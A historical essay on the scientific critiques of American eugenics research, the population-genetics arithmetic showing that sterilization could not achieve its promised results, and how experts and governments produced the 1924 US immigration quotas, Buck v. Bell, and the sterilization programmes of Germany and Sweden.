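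Joseph Gilman, who taught business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, criticised Laughlin's survey in 1924. According to Allen, Gilman objected that Laughlin had not corrected for age or sex, although most prisoners were men in their twenties and immigrant groups had a higher proportion of men than the general population. In 1916 state and federal prisons held twelve men for every woman.

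Sex alone could raise a group's score. Suppose, for illustration, that men are twelve times as likely as women to be in prison, whatever their nationality. If the general population is half male and a small immigrant group is 65% male, the group would score about 1.25 without any difference in behaviour. An excess of young adults would raise the score further.

Laughlin had also compared prisoners from 1921 with the 1910 census, although the 1920 census had been taken. A group that had grown from 2% to 2.4% of the population between the two censuses would score 1.2 for that reason alone. Combined with the effect of the excess of men, this raises the score to 1.5. Laughlin argued that the newest arrivals should not count because immigrants need time to get arrested and convicted. This argument has some merit, but the remedy was to compare people who had lived in the country equally long. The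 1910 census also left out immigrants who had arrived soon after it was taken and had been in the country for a decade.

Prisons in the northeast, where European immigrants were concentrated, returned Laughlin's questionnaire more often than prisons elsewhere, so the prisoners came disproportionately from the northeast, while the census covered the whole country. Laughlin calculated the margins of error but ignored them when he drew his conclusions. Even a perfect survey could only have shown that some nationalities went to prison more often, which might reflect poverty or policing as easily as heredity.

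Gilman's article came out in the *American Journal of Sociology* in July 1924, two months too late to affect the immigration law that Laughlin's testimony had supported.

### Why the critics had so little effect

In *The failure of a scientific critique*, Spencer and Paul (1998) point out that Heron and Pearson spotted most of the errors in the work of Davenport and Goddard at the time. Some historians assume that progress in genetics eventually exposed these errors, while others think they were already detectable. Spencer and Paul conclude that scientific criticism needs certain social conditions to take effect, even when it is correct.

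One such condition is presumably that the audience trusts the critic, and most geneticists did not trust Pearson's school. *Almost nothing is firmly established*, a history of heredity in psychiatry, describes how Pearson sided with the Oxford biologist Raphael Weldon in a long dispute with Bateson over Mendelism. Weldon died early, and Bateson's side won. Davenport had learned Pearson's statistical methods in London in 1899–1900 and joined the editors of the school's journal, *Biometrika*, but later fell out with them and resigned. When Heron published a pamphlet with "Mendelism" in its title, geneticists could easily take it as a continuation of the dispute. Allen grants that a lingering suspicion of Mendelism may have influenced the pamphlet. But most of Heron's complaints, such as that a person recorded as dying early was also recorded as having 12 children, did not depend on any theory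 of heredity.

The feud may explain why Heron's criticism failed in 1913, but it cannot explain why eugenic research continued for another quarter of a century. Morgan and Jennings were leading Mendelians, yet the ERO stayed open for about 15 years after their public criticism. Scientists who were not on Davenport's side in the feud also used his allies' data. In 1924 Fisher, one of the best statisticians alive, relied on Goddard's figures to argue that eugenic measures could reduce "feeblemindedness" quickly. Aylward and colleagues report that Leonard Darwin had supplied the figures. Fisher thought the genetics was more complicated than a single factor, but he accepted that there was considerable pedigree evidence for one. He wanted an estimate for a cause he believed in, and no better data existed.

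Private funding allowed the ERO to continue its work without answering its critics. Mary Harriman, the widow of a railway magnate, paid for the office from 1910, then gave it to the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research foundation, with an endowment of $500,000. The transfer took effect in January 1918, according to DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*. The ERO had its own journal and bulletins, so Davenport could keep publishing without persuading an outside editor.

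Money explains less about the silence of geneticists elsewhere. Thomas Matthew Morgan suggests that some may have feared offending funders, but at least one scientist with a great deal to lose spoke up. Oscar Riddle, who studied hormones, worked at Davenport's research station from 1913 to 1945. In 1928 he told a eugenics conference that the conditions in which a gene operates matter as much as the gene, and he kept his job. But Riddle was already a distinguished scientist, and a junior colleague might not have felt as safe.

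The ERO had a supply of willing staff because field work was one of the few scientific jobs open to women graduates. Many of the people it trained went on to work as eugenics specialists in hospitals and asylums, which helps explain how its methods spread. But field workers did not decide whether Carnegie kept funding the ERO.

A stronger explanation is that scientists dissented late and in private. In 1923 John Merriam, the president of the Carnegie Institution, asked Morgan, the biologist Raymond Pearl and other geneticists about the work at Cold Spring Harbor. All of them told him it was mostly second- or third-rate and poorly planned. Yet Arizona State University reports that most scientists respected the ERO until the late 1930s. Other scientists had no way of knowing what the geneticists had told Merriam, and for years the main detailed published critique was the one by Pearson's group,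 which they had reason to discount.

Merriam did know, however, and Carnegie still paid for the programme for another 16 years. Even trusted critics with direct access to the funder could not get the programme ended while that meant confronting Davenport, an eminent scientist who had run the station since 1904. Carnegie risked little by not acting on the private verdict of 1923. The risk grew as criticism became public after 1925, and again when Nazi Germany made eugenics a foundation of its policies.

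### The Carnegie reviews and the end of funding

Carnegie sent a committee of outside scientists, including the geneticist L. C. Dunn, to inspect the ERO in 1930. They criticised its reliance on the subjective judgements of field workers, much as Heron had done 17 years earlier. In a harsher second review, the committee found that hardly anyone had used the records, and that the office was spending its time and money on a "futile system for indexing" them.

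Historians disagree about when this second review took place, and Allen himself gives both 1935 and 1937. The earlier date is probably right, since *Statement on Eugenics Research* (Isaacs, 2020), a formal apology by Carnegie's president, also gives 1935. There may have been a later review as well, because the catalogue of Laughlin's papers at Truman State University lists notes he prepared for a Carnegie advisory committee, and the archivists tentatively date them to 1938 or 1939.

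Carnegie's reviewers also raised Morgan's question of definition, objecting that the ERO was collecting data on traits such as "sense of humor", loyalty and "holding a grudge", which few people outside a person's close friends could judge. They added that even eye colour was nearly worthless as evidence when an untrained observer recorded it.

Davenport's retirement in June 1934, before this review, made the office easier to close. Laughlin's health was failing, and his campaigns for sterilization and immigration restriction had become an embarrassment. Allen cannot say how much the scientific criticism contributed to Carnegie's decision but finds it hard to believe that it made no difference. The reviewers' findings gave Carnegie a scientific reason to stop, although the closure came four years after the probable date of the second review.

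In July 1939 Carnegie renamed the ERO the Genetics Record Office. Laughlin's report for that year covered the "human resources" of Connecticut, immigration, and the inheritance of speed in racehorses. Carnegie ended its funding on 31 December. Some work connected with the office continued until 1944, according to SNAC's *Eugenics Record Office*, an archival directory, and the records then went to an institute for human genetics at the University of Minnesota.

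## Did eugenic predictions survive calculation and measurement?

Heron, Morgan and Gilman attacked the evidence behind eugenics, but eugenicists also made predictions, which anyone could check without reading the ERO's files. In 1912 Davenport wrote that if society segregated "mental defectives" and antisocial people during their reproductive years, a single generation would reduce "the crop of defectives" to "practically nothing". The political scientist Diane Paul quotes this in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses* (2001) as an example of early enthusiasm for Mendelism. Other eugenicists predicted that the population's average intelligence would fall if nobody acted.

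Simple algebra shows that Davenport's prediction was wrong even if his theory of heredity was right. Psychologists who tested British schoolchildren did not find the predicted fall in intelligence. Neither result persuaded many eugenicists to give up.

### How many carriers there are

Confining or sterilizing people with a recessive condition does not stop carriers from passing on the gene, so the effect of such a policy depends on the number of carriers. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy supplied a method for estimating that number in a letter about Mendelism (Hardy, 1908), and the German doctor Wilhelm Weinberg found it independently the same year. Biologists call the result the Hardy-Weinberg proportions.

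Let q be the frequency of a recessive variant, meaning its share of all copies of that gene in the population. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a child's two copies are like two random draws from the same pool. The chance of drawing the recessive variant twice is q², so that is the share of people affected. Carriers, who have one recessive copy, make up 2q(1 − q) of the population, and the remaining (1 − q)² have none. For a condition that affects 1 person in 100, q is 0.1, so 18% of people are carriers.

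Now suppose that no affected person has children. The parents of the next generation are then all carriers or people with no recessive copy, who together make up (1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q) of the population, or (1 − q)(1 + q). Carriers pass on the recessive variant half the time, which contributes q(1 − q). Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the new frequency:

q₁ = q/(1 + q)

The value of 1/q rises by exactly 1 in each generation, so after n generations the frequency is q/(1 + nq). For the condition that affects 1 in 100 people, 1/q starts at 10 and rises to 11, 12 and 13, so the share of affected people falls to 1 in 121, 1 in 144 and 1 in 169. That is a fall of 17.4% after one generation and about 41% after three. After one generation, 83% of the original number would have remained, not the "practically nothing" that Davenport predicted.

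Rarer conditions fall much more slowly:

| People affected at the start | Carriers for each affected person | Fall after one generation | Generations needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18 | 17.4% | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61 | 6.0% | 68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 198 | 2.0% | 216 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 445 | 0.9% | about 480 |

The last row roughly matches phenylketonuria in Britain, the subject of Penrose's inaugural lecture as professor of eugenics, *Phenylketonuria* (1946). He collected three surveys covering 406 parents of people with the condition, and only two of those parents had it themselves. Affected people hardly ever had children, so sterilizing them would have changed almost nothing. Removing the variant would have meant sterilizing about 1% of the normal population, if doctors could have identified the carriers. Penrose said that "only a lunatic would advocate such a procedure"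 to prevent a handful of cases.

### Punnett and Fisher

The American geneticist Edward East pointed out in 1917 that most copies of a recessive variant are hidden in carriers. Punnett, who believed that "feeblemindedness" was recessive, then worked out the consequences with Hardy's help. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) reports that he published the figures in the last column of the table: 22, 68 and 216 generations. He also calculated that reducing the proportion of feebleminded Americans from an estimated 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would take over 250 generations, or about 8,000 years.

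Punnett still called a world without the feebleminded a "most desirable goal", but he thought that eugenicists would have to find the carriers and restrict their reproduction too. He and East speculated that feeblemindedness might not be completely recessive, in which case carriers might show some sign of it. But opponents of sterilization used his numbers. The Central Association for Mental Welfare, a British charity, put them in its pamphlets, and speakers cited them at a British Medical Association debate in 1923. In another debate among doctors, *Sterilization of the Unfit*, H. H. Carleton argued that the recessive factor was by then so widespread that sterilization was "merely pruning the periphery".

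Fisher replied in *The Eugenics Review* in July 1924, with encouragement from the Eugenics Society's leaders. He mostly kept Punnett's assumptions but presented the result as the reduction achieved in the first few generations, rather than the time needed for a tenfold reduction. Starting from 1 in 100, he got falls of 17.4% in one generation and over 40% in three. For Punnett's American figure of 3 in 1,000, he claimed a fall of "over 11%" in one generation. The formula gives 10.1%, but the error makes little difference to his argument.

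Punnett and Fisher both calculated correctly, but Punnett's question suits somebody who has promised to eliminate a condition, while Fisher's suits a government deciding what to do next year. Fisher also fairly pointed out that eugenicists had never aimed to eliminate the very last case. However, his choice of starting point matters a great deal, because the same formula can give a fall of 17% or 2% in a generation. A taxpayer in 1924 might have thought only the larger fall worthwhile.

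Fisher then attacked Punnett's assumptions as too unfavourable to eugenics. Hardy had warned in 1908 that other patterns of mating would give different results, and Fisher thought the feebleminded tended to marry one another because they drifted into the lowest social class. If many affected people have two affected parents, preventing those births achieves more than the formula predicts. *The Duty of Medicine to the Race (1929)*, a presidential address to a medical society in Bristol, reports Fisher's view that cases would probably fall by a third in the first generation. That is about twice his headline figure, presumably because it allows for such marriages.

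### The patients' parents

Punnett's assumptions imply how many affected people should have an affected parent, which doctors could check. An affected person inherits a recessive copy from each parent. If q is 0.1, each parent's other copy is ordinary 90% of the time, so both parents are unaffected in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and at least one is affected in the other 19%. The predicted fall of 17.4% is slightly smaller than 19% because the policy also prevents the births of some unaffected children. If the feebleminded often married one another, as Fisher believed, the share with an affected parent should be above 19%.

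Doctors who ran institutions reported a much lower share. Frank Gill, the superintendent of one in Lancashire, wrote in 1930 that very few parents of the 2,500 inmates at a local institution were certifiable, and that most were "decent self-supporting members of the community". Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist who chaired the Central Association's medical committee, called Fisher's figure an "absurdity" and said that about 5% of certified patients had parents who were also certified.

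Tredgold's 5% probably understates how many parents were affected. Britain began certifying people under the Mental Deficiency Act only in 1914, so many parents who might have met the definition had never been examined. But it was the right kind of number for judging the policy, because a law that applied only to certified people could not prevent births to anyone else. The 5% also fits badly with a single recessive gene causing a condition that affects 1 person in 100, the frequency Punnett and Fisher used. Under random mating, a 5% share would correspond to a condition affecting about 1 person in 1,560.

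The Eugenics Society had distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article and relied on his 17% figure in its campaign for a sterilization bill. Its president, Bernard Mallet, asked him for a longer pamphlet that would be "technical and rather difficult to understand", with a formula or two, to show doctors that genetics was more complicated than they assumed, but Fisher did not write it. In 1930, after Tredgold and others had objected, the society's secretary, C. P. Blacker, complained to Huxley that Fisher had only meant the figure as an "academic calculation" to correct a misleading use of Punnett's article. Blacker could not find out what figure Fisher would defend in practice, and the society left the number out of the next edition of its pamphlet.

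The figure was a projected fall in the number of cases, under assumptions that Fisher did not fully accept. Aylward and McGuire show that later historians have often misread it. John Macnicol took it for the proportion of cases due to heredity, and Richard Evans took it for the proportion of the British population that was "defective".

### Did eugenics rest on an elementary mistake?

In "Did Eugenics Rest on an Elementary Mistake?" (1998), Diane Paul and the geneticist Hamish Spencer, who also studied the reception of Heron's critique, argued against the account that geneticists and textbook authors have often given. In that account, science won: the Hardy-Weinberg proportions showed that eugenics was futile, and geneticists abandoned it. Paul restated the argument in 2001.

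Hardy and Weinberg published in 1908, and specialists understood the implications for eugenics by the early 1920s, yet several countries adopted compulsory sterilization in the 1930s. The people who worked out the implications, including East and Punnett, were eugenicists. Paul found no sign that the calculation had led any committed eugenicist to change sides. Eugenicists did stop promising to eliminate feeblemindedness in a generation or two, but they could reply that selection would work fairly quickly because feeblemindedness was common, or that a small reduction was better than none. Jennings, who did much to explain the mathematics to the public, still wrote that "every case saved is a gain".

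Paul and Spencer are right that the algebra alone cannot refute eugenics. A government can use it to estimate how many births a policy might prevent, but must still decide whether preventing them justifies sterilizing or locking up the parents. In the 1920s most people thought the theorem was a reason to look harder for carriers, but by the 1970s it looked like obvious proof that eugenics was futile. Paul attributes this change to the greater importance people later gave to individual rights.

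She admits that her evidence comes mainly from a few famous scientists who published in leading journals, and that doctors or the public may have reacted differently. Carleton's remark suggests that the calculation at least helped doctors who were already doubtful. The calculation also showed that Davenport's promise of success within a generation was impossible under his own theory, which gave any politician who had supported segregation because of that promise good reason to reconsider.

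### Penrose's survey at Colchester

Punnett's pessimism and Fisher's 17.4% both depended on treating feeblemindedness as a single recessive condition. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) quotes Fisher's statement that "no responsible authority would claim all the feebleminded cases are genetically alike". Fisher thought that several genes might each be able to produce the condition, and that lesser ones might decide borderline cases, but he left these possibilities out of his 17.4% calculation.

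From 1931 Penrose worked at the Royal Eastern Counties Institution in Colchester, where he studied 1,280 patients and their families to find out what conditions the patients had. He published the results in 1938. According to Aylward and colleagues, he concluded that the causes were a complex mix of genetic and environmental factors. In a preface to Penrose's later textbook, Haldane wrote that the survey had been the first to show concretely that mental defect had "a vast variety of different causes".

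Penrose's survey was of unusual quality. Richard Berry, who ran a colony for "mental defectives" near Bristol, presented a study of 1,050 patients at a genetics congress the following year. In *An Investigation into the Mental State of the Parents and Sibs* (Berry, 1939), he admitted that he knew the parents only through reports from doctors and official visitors, and noted that Penrose's study did not have this problem. Penrose warned against comparing one study of mental deficiency with another, because of the "formidable difficulties" in both. His survey is therefore stronger evidence that mental deficiency had varied causes than it is of the exact share due to each.

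That variety undermines the selection arithmetic. Suppose that 1 person in 100 is "feebleminded", but that the group consists of people with 100 different recessive conditions, each affecting 1 in 10,000. Preventing all of them from having children would reduce the total by about 2% in a generation, not 17.4%. It would have no hereditary effect on cases caused by infection or birth injury. Down syndrome, which is common in such institutions, usually results from an extra chromosome that appears when an egg forms, so nearly all the parents are unaffected. A fully dominant condition, by contrast, could almost disappear in a generation, apart from new mutations. Nobody could calculate the effect of sterilizing "the feebleminded" without knowing how many people belonged to each group.

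### The forecast of declining intelligence

Eugenicists worried about birth rates across the whole range of intelligence, not only among the "unfit". Surveys repeatedly found that children from large families scored lower on intelligence tests than children from small ones. Suppose that half of all couples score 105 and have two children each, while the other half score 95 and have three. If the children score the same as their parents, the average falls from 100 to 99 in one generation.

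The psychologist Raymond Cattell, who had a research fellowship from the Eugenics Society, tested ten-year-olds in Leicester and rural Devon. In *The Fight for Our National Intelligence* (1937), he estimated that average intelligence was falling by about one IQ point per decade. At that rate it would reach 70, a usual threshold for mental deficiency, in about three centuries.

Cattell tested his prediction himself in 1949 by giving the same test to a new group of ten-year-olds in Leicester. The average should have dropped by a little over one point in the thirteen years since the first test, but it had risen by about 1.3 points.

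The Scottish surveys tested the prediction on a much larger scale. In June 1932 the Scottish Council for Research in Education tested nearly every child in Scotland born in 1921, about 87,000 in all. The fear of decline led the council to repeat the survey on 4 June 1947 with children born in 1936, according to Lothian Birth Cohorts' *The Scottish Mental Survey of 1947*. Teachers gave 70,805 children the same test, which the psychologist Godfrey Thomson had devised at Moray House in Edinburgh. It had 71 questions and a maximum score of 76.

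The average score rose from 34.5 to 36.7, or about two IQ points. At the rate Cattell predicted, it should have fallen by about one and a half IQ points. Chance cannot explain the difference, because the surveys covered almost everyone in both age groups. The ERO had never run a test like this, in which the prediction came before the data and the measurement did not depend on field workers' opinions of a family.

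### The "paradox"

The 1947 survey again found lower scores in larger families, which was the reason for expecting a decline, but scores had not declined. Eugenicists and psychologists came to call this a paradox. Cattell and others suggested that intelligence had declined genetically, but that better schooling and more practice with tests had raised scores and hidden the decline.

That was possible, because intelligence tests were more common in British schools by 1947 than in 1932, and practice raises scores. The girls' average also rose by about 3.2 points, while the boys' rose by only 1.4. Brothers and sisters inherit their genes from the same parents, so this difference almost certainly came from something other than heredity.

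But this explanation weakened the theory it was meant to defend. If schooling and practice could raise a country's average score in 15 years by more than the predicted decline, then differences in schooling, housing or food might also explain why children from large families scored lower. The forecast depended on that gap being mainly genetic. Eugenicists were also treating the evidence unequally, since they would surely have accepted a fall in scores as confirmation.

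Penrose similarly concluded in his 1949 textbook that a slight improvement in conditions during one generation "could easily swamp any effect due to changes in gene frequency". He relied partly on the statistical methods that Fisher had invented in 1918 and used to argue for eugenics.

Part of the paradox arose because researchers surveyed schoolchildren, which left out couples without children. Suppose half the couples in a low-scoring group have four children and half have none, while every couple in a high-scoring group has two. The low-scoring children in the survey would all come from families of four children and the high-scoring children from families of two, although both groups average two children per couple. The ERO had made a related mistake when it missed carrier couples whose children were all unaffected.

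In 1962 the geneticist Sheldon Reed and his colleagues, at the Minnesota institute that had taken over the ERO's records, included the childless brothers and sisters of the parents they studied. People with low scores were childless more often, and once these childless people were counted, the low scorers' supposed advantage in number of children disappeared. Bodmer and colleagues cite another American data set, collected by Carl Bajema, that also did not show the simple inverse relation between intelligence and fertility that Fisher had assumed.

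The Scottish results do not prove that the children's genes had improved, because fifteen years is about half a generation, far too short for natural selection to produce such a rise. They also do not rule out a small genetic decline, because test scores depend on both genes and conditions. To separate the two, researchers would have had to measure the genes directly, which nobody could do in 1947.

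In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues studied about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 and found that gene variants associated with longer schooling had become slightly rarer. The average of a genetic score combining these variants had fallen by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, so the full change may be larger. But eugenicists had predicted a noticeable decline within a few decades, and over the same period test scores rose substantially in most countries that kept records.

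## How did eugenic experts and governments strengthen each other?

By the time the 1947 Scottish survey contradicted the forecast of declining intelligence, American states had sterilized tens of thousands of people, and German courts had ordered the sterilization of about 400,000. Experts and officials had helped each other bring this about. Scientific testimony made sterilization laws look like public health measures. The laws then created courts and clinics whose staff took the hereditary theory for granted, and eugenicists cited the staff's case records as new evidence. Britain had similar experts and arguments, but its Parliament refused to allow even voluntary sterilization.

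### The 1924 Immigration Act

Laughlin first addressed the immigration committee of the House of Representatives in April 1920. The chairman, Albert Johnson, introduced him as a man "who came at our request", according to the transcript of Laughlin's *Biological aspects of immigration* (1920). Johnson and two other members then asked him to study "degeneracy" among immigrants. When Laughlin presented his results, in *Analysis of America's Modern Melting Pot*, he reminded the committee of that request and said he was working under its "immediate auspices". Johnson, a former newspaper editor, declared the data "both biologically and statistically thorough, and apparently sound". The data included the prison figures that Gilman later criticized in detail.

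Laughlin then spent six months in Europe as the personal representative of the Secretary of Labor. He told a reporter there that America should choose its immigrants on a biological basis, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Propose Biological Tests for Immigrants*. He was therefore working within government, and the committee needed little persuading. Its members had asked for his research and were less interested in contrary evidence. They gave Jennings only a few minutes when he came to criticise Laughlin's figures.

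The act of May 1924 set each nationality's yearly immigration quota at 2% of the number of its people living in the United States in 1890, before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. The previous law had set it at 3% of the number in 1910. Italy's quota fell from about 42,000 to under 4,000, while Germany's fell only from about 68,000 to 51,000.

Yuill (2021), in *America must remain American*, argues that historians have overrated eugenics as a cause of the 1924 immigration act. Trade unions wanted less competition for jobs, and fear of revolutionaries had helped the 1921 quota law pass the Senate 78 to 1. The 1924 act also shut out the Japanese, a long-standing demand of West Coast politicians that did not depend on Laughlin's figures. Yerkes, who had directed the US Army's intelligence tests, admitted that nobody had yet found a scientific way to measure racial differences.

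Yuill adds that Laughlin's testimony dealt more with "social inadequates" in general than with nationality. This claim does not fit the "Melting Pot" study, which Laughlin designed to compare nationalities. Congress would almost certainly have restricted immigration without him. His figures probably mattered more to the choice of the 1890 census, because they gave its members a scientific-sounding reason to prefer northern Europeans.

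### Carrie Buck

Albert Priddy, the superintendent of Virginia's State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded, began sterilizing women in 1916 without clear legal authority. One of them, Willie Mallory, sued him. Priddy won by claiming medical necessity, but the judge reportedly warned him to stop until the law changed. Legislators laughed at his first sterilization bill, which got a single vote in committee. In 1924, when the state was short of money and its institutions were overcrowded, a new bill passed with only two votes against. Its author, the lawyer Aubrey Strode, borrowed wording from Laughlin's model law.

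Priddy wanted a test case before he operated on anyone under the new law. He chose Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old whose mother, Emma, was already at the Colony. Buck's foster parents had sent her there after she became pregnant. She later said their nephew had raped her. Her lawyer, Irving Whitehead, called no witnesses. The Colony paid him, and he had voted for Priddy's earlier sterilizations when he was on its board.

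Four experts testified for the Colony in November 1924. Priddy and Joseph DeJarnette ran state institutions. Arthur Estabrook, from the Carnegie Institution's genetics department, had investigated Buck's family, according to DocsTeach's *Testimony of A.H. Estabrook* (1924). Laughlin testified in writing and never met Buck.

Laughlin based that statement, *Analysis of the Hereditary Nature of Carrie Buck*, on "facts" that Priddy had supplied. Priddy reported that intelligence tests gave Carrie a mental age of nine and Emma one of just under eight. He called the family "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless", but admitted that it was "impossible to get intelligent and satisfactory data" about them. Laughlin still concluded that the chance of a non-hereditary cause was "exceptionally remote". He argued that Carrie had moved to a better home at four but got no further than the sixth grade. By Priddy's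 own account, however, she reached the sixth grade in five years of school, which is normal progress. One of her teachers had rated her lessons and behaviour "very good".

The evidence about Carrie's daughter, Vivian, was weaker still. When Vivian was about seven months old, a social worker thought she was "not quite normal". Vivian made her school's honor roll before she died of an infection at eight.

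The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilization law by eight votes to one on 2 May 1927. In the Court's opinion, reprinted in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a state may sterilize inmates of its institutions who have hereditary "insanity or imbecility", even if it doesn't apply the same rule to people outside. He compared the operation to compulsory vaccination, although the vaccination law that the Court had upheld in 1905 only fined people who refused. He then wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." The word "imbeciles" was wrong even in the terminology of the time, in which a person with a mental age of nine was a "moron", a milder grade.

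No court tested the claim about heredity. Laughlin accepted Priddy's facts without checking them, and the trial judge accepted the experts' conclusions because nobody disputed them. Holmes wrote that the Court could not say "as matter of law that the grounds do not exist". Whitehead did not mention that competent authorities disputed the benefits of sterilization until he had lost and asked for a rehearing. The Court refused, and Priddy's successor, John Bell, sterilized Buck on 19 October 1927.

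The ruling quickly changed the work of American institutions. Within a year Bell was asking for extra money to pay a surgeon, and by 1933 the Colony regarded sterilization as its most important function. In a history of the case, Cohen reports that institutions admitted many women solely to sterilize and release them. Men had been a slight majority of the inmates sterilized until then, but women made up 67% over the next five years.

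Bell reported in 1930 that Buck had "made good" since her release. He meant this as praise for the policy, but it is better evidence that she had never been feebleminded. Undark's *In the Letters of an 'Imbecile,' the Sham, and Shame, of Eugenics* (2017) makes a similar point about at least eight letters she wrote between 1927 and 1934, mostly to Bell and a nurse at the Colony. An institution that counts every released patient as a success will never find out that it is sterilizing people who don't meet its own criteria.

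### The German law and the geneticists' bargain

German eugenicists had drafted a sterilization law before the Nazis came to power. In July 1932 a group of scientists and officials in Prussia, the largest German state, proposed to allow sterilization with the patient's consent. One of the scientists was the geneticist Richard Goldschmidt, who was Jewish and later had to leave the country. The proposal did not become law, but the Nazi government adopted a compulsory sterilization law on 14 July 1933, less than six months after Hitler became chancellor.

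The *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases* (1933), reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, covers eight conditions, including schizophrenia, epilepsy and deafness, and adds chronic alcoholism. Epilepsy, blindness and deafness count only if hereditary, but mental deficiency need only be "congenital", meaning present from birth. Infection or injury before birth can also cause congenital conditions, so officials did not have to prove inheritance for mental deficiency, the largest group of cases.

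State doctors and the heads of institutions could apply to have someone sterilized. A hereditary health court, made up of a judge and two doctors, then decided the case, and the police could use force to carry out its decision. In 1934 these courts ordered sterilization in nearly nine out of ten of the cases they decided. The law let people argue that they were not ill or that their illness was not hereditary, but it also required at least one of the doctors judging them to have special training in eugenics.

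Scientists gained much from the law. The psychiatrist Ernst Rüdin, who directed a research institute in Munich, helped prepare it and co-wrote the official commentary that guided the courts. Eugen Fischer, who directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology, Human Heredity and Eugenics in Berlin, had annoyed the Nazis early in 1933 by saying that racial mixing was not always harmful, but he soon came to terms with them. His institute dismissed its head of eugenics, a Catholic whom the regime distrusted, and gave the post to Fritz Lenz, who also received a professorship in Berlin. The institute trained doctors for the new system and kept its public funding, and Fischer became rector of Berlin University.

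Fischer's colleague Otmar von Verschuer got his own institute in Frankfurt in 1935, where his staff examined local people and wrote opinions for the courts. This work gave him families and twins to study. But any researcher who counted the courts' verdicts as cases of hereditary disease was assuming what the research was supposed to show. Verschuer returned to Berlin in 1942 as Fischer's successor. During the war, his former assistant Josef Mengele sent the Berlin institute blood samples and eyes from prisoners at Auschwitz.

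The law also pleased American eugenicists. Laughlin's journal, Eugenical News, published a full translation with a commentary, *Eugenical Sterilization in Germany* (1933). The commentary called the law "clean-cut, direct and 'model'", linked it to the American model law, and presented it as hard to divert from its "purely eugenical purpose". Heidelberg University gave Laughlin an honorary doctorate in 1936. Eugenicists in each country could now cite the other country as proof that respectable governments agreed with them.

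### How many people governments sterilized

| Country | Period | People sterilized | Per 100,000 residents in the early 1930s |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907–1970s | 60,000–70,000 | 50–57 |
| Germany | 1934–1945 | about 400,000 | about 600 |
| Sweden | 1935–1975 | about 63,000, of whom about 27,000 under force or pressure | about 1,000, or 440 under force or pressure |

The number of people sterilized under American eugenics programs is uncertain. Undark gives 60,000 people in 32 states, while Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* (1927) gives almost 70,000 in 31 states, about 20,000 of them in California. Virginia sterilized about 8,300 people under its 1924 law.

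The Swedish figures come from a government inquiry, which estimated in 2000 that Sweden had sterilized 21,000 people by force and pressured another 6,000 into agreeing. Many of the others sterilized were women who wanted no more children. Even if we count only the 27,000 who were forced or pressured, Sweden sterilized a far larger share of its population than the United States did. Sweden's parliament had founded a State Institute for Racial Biology in 1922. Dictatorship made the German programme faster and more violent, but Sweden ran a large programme while remaining a democratic welfare state with a free press.

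### Why the British bill failed

On 21 July 1931 Major Archibald Church, a Labour MP, asked the House of Commons for leave to introduce a sterilization bill he had prepared with the Eugenics Society. At the time, sterilization for non-medical reasons was illegal in Britain even at the patient's request, according to The Spectator's *The Sterilization Bill*. Church wanted to allow it for "mental defectives" who applied themselves, or whose spouse, parents or guardians applied. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, he cited an official estimate of 300,000 "defectives" in the country, only 25,000 of whom were in institutions. He claimed the support of 53 local councils and much of the medical profession. He also said that, in his own opinion, the bill was "merely a first step" towards compulsory sterilization.

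Another Labour MP, the doctor Hyacinth Morgan, replied for the opponents. He called the bill "anti-working class legislation" and asked why no expert had recommended sterilizing the royal families that carried haemophilia. He thought that better diagnosis explained the apparent increase in mental deficiency, and he blamed many cases on poverty, infection and bad midwifery. These were good points, although he also talked some nonsense about billions of ancestral germ cells. The House refused leave to introduce the bill by 167 votes to 89. Some of the bill's supporters blamed the defeat on MPs' fear of religious voters.

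The vote followed one short speech on each side, so it does not show that Parliament had weighed the science and rejected it. An official committee under the civil servant Laurence Brock, with Fisher and Tredgold among its members, still recommended voluntary sterilization in 1934. The government took no action, even though associations of local councils and mental hospitals asked the Minister of Health in May 1935 to legislate on the committee's report, according to Mental Welfare.

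In Britain, experts, laws and institutions strengthened one another only in part. The Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 created institutions, and the councils that had to pay for them lobbied for sterilization. But people who worked in those institutions also produced evidence against it. Gill and Tredgold reported that few patients had certifiable parents, and Penrose found over years of work at Colchester that mental deficiency had varied causes. They could publish such findings without losing their posts, and no British law gave superintendents the power Priddy had to choose whom to sterilize. Institutions built on a theory are more likely to confirm it when the staff who collect the evidence also need the theory to justify their work.

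### Did science drive the policy?

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Law Authorizes Sterilization for Prevention of Hereditary Diseases* describes the law as fulfilling aims that eugenicists had long held. Aylward and colleagues similarly write that geneticists' testimony helped secure the ruling in *Buck v. Bell*. This is true if Estabrook and Laughlin count as geneticists, but no scientist of Morgan's or Jennings's standing testified. Both accounts present governments as carrying out ideas that came from scientists.

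The timing suggests that politicians had more control than mutual support would imply. Virginia's legislators laughed at sterilization around 1918 but approved it in 1924, after the budget had changed, although the case for the inheritance of feeblemindedness had, if anything, become weaker. German experts failed to get a voluntary sterilization law passed in 1932, but a new government passed a compulsory one a year later. British experts failed to get a law even with the backing of an official committee. Johnson's committee commissioned its own expert and praised his figures.

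Experts gave officials a justification for sterilization. Without a theory of heredity, an official could have argued for confining Carrie Buck but would have found it much harder to explain why she should never have another child. Experts also shaped the details, from the wording of Virginia's law to the training of the doctors on German courts. They seem to have influenced whom the laws covered more than whether the laws passed.

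### After 1945

The Allies closed the German hereditary health courts in 1945, but few of the scientists involved suffered for it. Verschuer paid a fine and became a professor of human genetics at Münster in 1951, and Lenz had a post at Göttingen by 1946.

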